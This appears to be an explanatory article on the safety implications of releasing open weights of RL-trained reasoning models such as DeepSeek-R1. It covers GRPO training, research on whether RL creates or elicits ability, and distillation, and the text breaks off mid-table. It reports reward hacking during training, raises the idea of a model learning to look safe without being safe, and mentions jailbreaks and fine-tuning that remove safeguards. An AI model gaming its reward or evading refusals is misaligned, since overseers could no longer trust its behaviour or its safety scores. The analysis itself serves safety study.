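# Safety implications of releasing the weights of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning

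## Reasoning models and open weights: the background

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers make such models mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Some developers keep the finished model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as files that anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 this way in January 2025, and Chinese, American and French developers have since done the same with stronger models.

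### Weights, base models and reasoning traces

The published files contain the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what text the model produces from its input. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. According to the company's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). A model that large needs a server with several data-centre chips, so DeepSeek also published smaller models trained on R1's outputs, a technique known as distillation.

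Training sets the weights in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which for DeepSeek-V3 came to 14.8 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which will continue any text it is given but has not been trained to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse requests. In practice, the two phases are not quite separate. Guo and colleagues collected their pre-training text from ordinary web pages and e-books, and found that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly absorbed knowledge from them.

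Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with RL. Post-training gives a model its conversational manner and its habit of long reasoning, and developers also use it to teach the model to refuse certain requests. For R1, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained a separate scoring model on them. During the last stage of RL, the scoring model rated R1's responses to safety-related prompts. These ratings fed into the reward, so any caution R1 learned from them is stored in the same weights as its ability to do algebra.

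The intermediate text that a reasoning model writes is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. R1 puts tags around the trace to separate it from the answer, and a trace can run from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues print part of a trace in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero, a sister model, works on an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides, rearranges, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and goes back to the start to check its steps. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can read the whole trace, whereas the operator of a hosted service decides how much of it users see.

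### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source", a term from software, also requires the materials that let other people study how a program was made and rebuild it. For a language model, those would include the training code and a description of the training data. Companies and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably, and DeepSeek says it open-sources its models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, names the two separately in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

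Many releases fall somewhere in between. The American company Reflection AI published the weights of its model Beam together with the post-training recipes (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed paper on the method.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. R1 came out under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, sorts open-weight models into "unrestricted" and "restricted use", and puts Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in the restricted group. A licence can create legal duties for people who download a model, but it has no effect on what the model can technically do.

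### One request by two routes

Guo and colleagues say that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for manufacturing explosives.

On a hosted service, a user sends a request to the developer's servers through a website or an API, which lets other programs call the model. A filter there can block the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the developer's software adds standing instructions and runs the model, which may decline because of its refusal training. If the model complies, a second filter can still block the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also keep a record of the exchange, connect it with others from the same account, and close the account.

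Suppose the same person downloads the weights from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish them, and runs the model on a rented server. The model may still refuse the request, because the results of refusal training are part of the weights. But no other safeguard applies, because the filters, standing instructions and account records were separate software on the developer's machines and were not included in the download.

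Built-in safeguards come with a model's weights, while whoever runs the model adds external safeguards. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek judged R1's safety moderate with the built-in safeguards alone, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and superior with the company's "risk control system" added. Both ratings are the developer's own, and only the moderate one applies to the model as downloaded.

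Other developers also distinguish between a model and the safeguards on its hosted service. When the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, it warned that its API guardrails do not automatically carry over to self-hosted copies and that teams running the model themselves must supply their own, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). In a December 2026 policy, DeepSeek committed to switching off its service's protections when testing any model it is considering for download, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

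Cloud companies also download open weights and sell access to them. Inc. Russia noted that they could do this with R1 without DeepSeek's involvement. Each company chooses its own filters and record-keeping, which may be stricter or looser than the developer's, or absent.

### What a release of weights changes

Unlike the provider of a hosted service, a developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall the model, observe its use, or stop anyone from modifying it.

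A developer cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. On its own hosted service, it can replace a model for every user at once in an afternoon. In September 2026, for example, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its service and announced that requests for V4-Pro would go to the newer V4.1-Flash from the 14th of the month (DeepSeek, 2026). The Russian weekly АиФ noted in *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, an article on DeepSeek's December policy, that versions people have already downloaded will go on working whatever the company decides. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one stays in circulation.

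A company that serves a model from its own cloud can monitor requests and update its protections in response. Once the weights are public, other people run the model on their own hardware and the developer keeps little of that control, as Inc. Russia explained. Many users want open weights for this reason. For example, a firm with confidential data can keep all of it in-house.

Modifying a model means training it further or editing its weights directly. Businesses do this to fit a model to their own tasks, and according to АиФ, many Russian companies start from Chinese models for this purpose. The same access also lets people alter a model's built-in safeguards. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper's safety statement, writing that a public model is open to fine-tuning "that could compromise inherent safety protections".

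### From o1 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept its weights closed. Until then, open developers had been slow to match closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 arrived four months after o1-preview, and the post describes it as the first really capable open reasoning model.

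DeepSeek issued an updated R1 in May 2025. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, a closed and considerably stronger model. The table lists selected models from the data Epoch AI publishes with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Weights | ECI |
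|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | DeepSeek | Open | 142.19 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Alibaba | Open | 145.81 |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 140.79 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 150.00 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open, restricted use | 145.60 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Closed | 153.45 |
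| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Open | 146.46 |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | Open | 146.62 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Open | 151.60 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 158.22 |

Each of these open model lines has had newer releases since. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion weights, on 10 September 2026, and credited its results partly to RL on a larger scale than before. Franzen (2026), covering the launch for the technology site VentureBeat, reports that the weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, as R1's were. DeepSeek released an update on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. A larger V4.1-Pro was still to come when V4.1-Flash launched.

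Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, around the start of November. Mistral gave the model three more weeks of RL after the preview version, and users can choose low, medium or high reasoning. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same week, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. Z.ai's current model is GLM-5.3. Alibaba's Qwen line includes the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and Xiaomi publishes the MiMo line.

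It is now less certain that the strongest future models will join this list. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy allows the company to withhold a model's weights if it cannot show that the model is safe enough, though the policy does not name any model that the company intends to keep closed.

### The lag behind closed models

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the ECI. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 in April 2026, slightly below the closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. Any single comparison is rough, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159.

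Emberson's previous estimate for Epoch AI, from October 2025, was three months and around 7 points. The May figure is the latest general estimate in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject. Epoch's October 2026 estimate for cyber capabilities is longer, at six to seven months. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report gave a range of two to five months, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

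These figures are for the strongest open models, most of which need data-centre hardware. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag frontier models by a year or less in performance.

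## How reinforcement learning produces multi-step reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. In the simplest version of the method, the model writes its own attempts without being shown how to reason, and a program checks the final answers. Long reasoning traces become common because attempts that contain them are more often right. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, Tulu 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath, which also introduced GRPO.

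### One training step of GRPO

A training step begins with questions whose answers a program can check. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each step in training R1-Zero used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. It chose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigned, so the 16 answers differed. A rule then gave each answer a reward, for example 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

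GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer is than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is their standard deviation.

Suppose the model gets a geometry question right in 4 of 16 attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The four positive advantages add up to 6.93 and the twelve negative ones to −6.93, so training shifts probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. The same arithmetic for other groups of 16 gives these values:

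| Right answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.938 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A single correct answer among fifteen failures is strongly reinforced, but the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. Every reward in such a group equals the mean, so the numerator of the advantage is zero. The denominator is zero too, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) add a tiny constant to it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which makes the advantage exactly zero. This matters little for questions the model already solves every time, but the model also learns nothing from questions it never solves, however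 often they come up.

The update changes the weights so as to increase the following objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives output $o_i$ to question $q$. The symbol $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ stands for the model as it was when it wrote the answers. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions from the training set and over the groups of answers sampled for them.

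The ratio $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The two probabilities can differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the weights after each batch. Raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative.

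The clip function limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. It replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range, and the min takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. Once a right answer has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, making it even more likely brings no further gain. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first RL stage, which puts the limits at −9 and 11. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so at this setting clipping only restrains increases. DeepSeek found that a lower $\varepsilon$ cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

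The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, $\pi_{ref}$. It uses an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

This is zero when the two models give the output the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept the model close to a recent version of itself, but over thousands of steps the model could still move far from the base model.

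GRPO is related to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training chatbots on human preferences, but requires less computation. PPO needs an additional value model, typically about as large as the model being trained, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek explains in the supplement to the 2025 *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning because the model may later abandon what it has just written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's mean reward. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its default settings but nearly caught up after careful tuning.

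### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying this RL procedure directly to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example solutions. The prompt asked the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. An accuracy reward checked the final answer, either by matching it against the known solution or by running code against test cases. A format reward of equal weight checked the tags. Because of the format reward, the model could still learn to use the tags properly from a group of 16 wrong answers, though not to do the maths.

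The reasoning problems DeepSeek used for RL included 26,000 maths questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and a set of programming tasks. Nearly half of the science questions were about chemistry and almost a third were about biology. The company left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. The average human entrant scored 37.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95% early in training and stayed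 there.

The traces grew longer as training went on, although DeepSeek did not reward length. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the cap, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. To measure changes in the reasoning, DeepSeek had three people choose words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and counted them in the model's output. The count rose five- to seven-fold over the run. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so part of this increase may reflect length.

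The AIME score also calls for some caution, because the base model's training data run to July 2024, several months after the exam, and may include its questions. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with test questions or their solutions, including about six million mathematics texts, but acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. But contamination would affect the starting score as well as the final one, so it does not easily explain a rise of 62 points.

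R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which is mostly in those two languages. R1-Zero was also poor at ordinary assistant work. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows formatting instructions, while the finished R1 scored 83.3%.

### The stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, in four stages that alternate between supervised fine-tuning and RL.

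In the cold-start stage, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand examples to give it a readable style. To make the examples, DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve problems many times and kept the correct, legible solutions. Human annotators then rewrote some of the traces conversationally, and a language model rewrote more in the same way, with people checking the results. DeepSeek did this mostly for commercial reasons, since users find a trace more engaging when it reads like a person thinking aloud. R1's traces use "I", while R1-Zero's tended to use "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek warns in the *Nature* supplement that its engineers designed this style and that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

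In the second stage, DeepSeek ran GRPO on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, as it had for R1-Zero. It added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable but slightly worsened coding performance.

The third stage was supervised fine-tuning on 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct solutions written by the second-stage model, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this stage as further training of the second-stage model, but DeepSeek says it went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned that instead. If so, R1 first acquired its long reasoning by imitating an earlier RL-trained model, much as the company's smaller distilled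 models did.

The final stage was another 1,700 steps of RL, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and two learned reward models for general prompts. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and the safety model on the labelled responses described in the previous section. It used the general prompts and their reward models only in the last 400 steps. According to the survey, this is because preference rewards become usable once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

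The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* show what each stage contributed. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reasoning RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
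| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The later training stages mainly improved usability. R1 is only slightly better than R1-Zero at competition maths, and worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek also published R1-Zero's weights, so a model with this level of scientific reasoning is available for download without a safety training stage.

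DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. Training R1-Zero cost $202,000, using 512 chips for about 198 hours. Creating the fine-tuning data cost $10,000, and training R1 cost $82,000. The total excludes the base model, which cost far more to train, and earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. It still gives a rough idea of what someone who can download a base model of similar quality would spend on computing to add reasoning.

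Few developers publish this much about their training. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that it is very hard to judge whether a system poses risks without such disclosure (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety.

### What a correctness reward leaves out

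The accuracy reward compares a final answer with a known solution and does not account for whether the answer could hurt anyone. A correct answer about a dangerous chemical reaction would receive the same reward of 1 as a correct answer about a triangle. A refusal would receive 0 because it contains no correct answer. If other attempts in the group succeeded, the refusal would have a negative advantage, and training would make it less likely. This effect may be small in practice because exam questions rarely give a model reason to refuse.

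Any caution has to come from other training. For R1, the only RL that trained caution used a safety reward model in the final 400 steps. That model scored the whole response, including the trace, whereas the helpfulness model scored only the final answer. But DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and scored the responses with the matching reward model. The safety model therefore never scored answers to maths, coding and science problems, or to ordinary requests for help. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the RL problems, as discussed in a later section.

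A learned reward model is less reliable than a rule. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that human preferences are subjective, while maths and code have answers that a program can verify. If a reward model has a systematic bias, the model in training can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness reward model. Over roughly 700 steps, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined.

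This is why DeepSeek confined its preference rewards to the last 400 steps. The same restriction limited how much safety training R1 received through RL. DeepSeek did not report reward hacking of the safety model, but that model is also a learned scorer and could have the same weakness. In that case, more training steps could teach a model to write text that scores as safe without becoming any safer. A rule-based reward would avoid this problem, but no simple rule can determine whether an arbitrary answer is harmful.

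### Does RL create ability or bring it out?

Since R1-Zero learned only from its own attempts, training could reinforce only what the model already did at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about how far this limits the method. Some think RL makes a model reliable at what the base model could already do sometimes, while others think it produces reasoning that the base model did not have.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1%, but a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A large k therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses.

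The team compared base models, mainly Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with RL-trained versions of them. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

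A hypothetical example shows how RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Its average pass@1 is 1%, and its average pass@256 is 92%. RL then makes a successful line of reasoning dominant on one problem but eliminates it on the other, so the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls to 50%.

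Yue and colleagues found further evidence for this reading. A base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version could. It also gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them, though this test covered only two problems. However, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's outputs beat its base model at every k, because it had learned from a stronger teacher.

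DeepSeek gives a similar account. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek notes that the base model's training data contained a large amount of written-out reasoning, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

One objection to pass@k is that it rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model with enough attempts may reach the right one through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning trace and the answer were correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

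They also offered a mathematical reason why RL should improve the reasoning even though the reward looks only at the answer. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does (not the penalty coefficient from before), and $p$ the share of traces that are correct. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{faulty reasoning: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

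where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as correct reasoning succeeds more often than faulty reasoning, the upper hand goes to correct reasoning. With $\alpha$ = 0.9, $\beta$ = 0.2 and $p$ = 0.3, for instance, the values are +1.00 and −0.43. A lucky guess still gets a positive advantage in any single case, but guesses lose out on average.

The guessing objection only partly answers the original finding. Yue and colleagues anticipated it and read the traces for the hardest problems by hand. The base model produced at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is close to impossible. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the traces. They checked its reliability by hand, but such a model may grade traces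 that resemble its own more leniently.

Cai and colleagues accept the finding for ordinary RL and explain it with the all-wrong groups described above. On problems at the edge of a model's ability, every attempt fails, so there is no advantage to learn from. In their experiments on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They then sampled each problem 256 times to find those the model could barely solve or just failed to solve, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these, and ran RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. This shows that a very small amount of outside help can raise the limit of a model's ability, but not that RL invents reasoning on its own, since the new ideas came from the stronger model.

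RL may also build new abilities by combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model which practises simple sub-tasks can assemble chains of reasoning that the base model did not contain. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds support in earlier experiments for the idea that RL combines existing skills, but says it is unclear how far models can learn completely new ones. It also cites theoretical work showing that RL often needs a base model that already produces the desired behaviour fairly frequently.

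Studies of models' internals have not settled whether RL creates new reasoning abilities or strengthens existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, patterns of internal activity that researchers can isolate, during training. Most of the features linked to reasoning were already in the base model and grew stronger, but 13 had no measurable link to reasoning in the first checkpoints and a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors and concluded that RL changes the output probabilities but leaves those representations largely unchanged. Both results could be right, because they concern different parts of the model's behaviour.

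For single-answer maths problems and ordinary RL on models of this size, the evidence favours the view that RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. None of these experiments repeated DeepSeek's training at the scale of R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would change the result.

### RL with tools

R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It was also not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering tasks because checking each attempt took too long. The company expected to address both limits in later versions.

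In RL with tools, the model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of turns. The reward comes from a check at the end, such as whether software the model was asked to repair passes its tests. GRPO can compare a group of these attempts in the same way as a group of written answers. Because the model receives new information during the attempt, it can correct course in ways that a longer reasoning trace alone would not allow.

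Multi-turn interaction may also change the answer to the dispute over whether RL expands what a model can do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) adds a second number to pass@k: T, the number of rounds of interaction the model gets. On tasks that required combining several steps of tool use, the RL-trained model pulled further ahead of the base model as the number of attempts increased, the opposite of the pattern in maths. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data made the model worse than its base at the same tasks. Zhai concludes that the gain came from the model's own exploration rather than from exposure to the data. This is one study, but it fits Yue and colleagues' suggestion that a lack of multi-turn interaction might have caused the limit they found.

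The 2025 maths experiments may understate what the additional RL contributed to open models of late 2026, such as V4.1-Flash and Mistral Large 4, if some of that RL took place in tool-using environments.

### Judging a released base model

A developer that publishes a base model's weights gives others part of what they need to make a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of R1-Zero's training, and RL costing about $202,000 raised that to 77.9%. Someone who had tested only the base model, with one attempt per question, would have badly underestimated what it could be trained to do.

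If Yue and colleagues are right, sampling several hundred answers to each test problem gives a better estimate of what ordinary RL can later make a model do reliably. The share of problems solved at least once would be an approximate ceiling. If RL with tools or a few examples from a stronger model can exceed that ceiling, as Zhai and Cai and colleagues found, even this test underestimates what the model could do after such training. The evaluator would have to do some RL on the base model and test the result.

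To use either RL or repeated sampling, the person who downloads the weights needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. RL needs a reward, and repeated sampling is of little use to someone who cannot recognise the correct answer among 256. A checker is often easy to build for software, including attacks on computer systems, because a program either works or does not. Checking a laboratory procedure may require an experiment, which makes RL much slower, though *DeepSeek-R1* mentions biological and chemical reagents as tools that future systems could use to test their answers in the real world.

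## How reasoning is copied into smaller models

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate text written by another, the teacher. DeepSeek published six students alongside R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest can run on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek trained all six with supervised fine-tuning alone, without RL, so they learned to reason from examples rather than trial and error.

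### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned each of six existing models, four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, on the 804,745 examples it had assembled for the third stage of R1's own training. About 78% of the examples were problems in maths, code, science and logic, and the rest were general requests. For each problem, DeepSeek sampled several solutions, kept only correct ones, and discarded any whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read.

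Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to lower the following loss on each example:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the teacher's text, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The teacher's next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the student gives it a probability of 0.9.

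GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer, but this loss corrects the student at every token. The maths examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so each provided thousands of corrections. The student also learns from problems it would never have solved itself, whereas a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the students went through the examples two or three times in batches of 64, or between 25,000 and 38,000 updates. The table shows the model each student started from and how often the student was right in a single attempt. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

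| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
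| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on competition maths by almost 20 points but scored far lower on science questions and programming. Imitating reasoning traces can teach a small model to work carefully through algebra, but it does much less to supply chemistry or biology facts that the model never stored.

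### Distillation against direct RL

DeepSeek also tested whether training a smaller model directly with RL could match distillation. It used the R1-Zero method to train Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems. It then compared the result with the distilled model built on the same base model, and with QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
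|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
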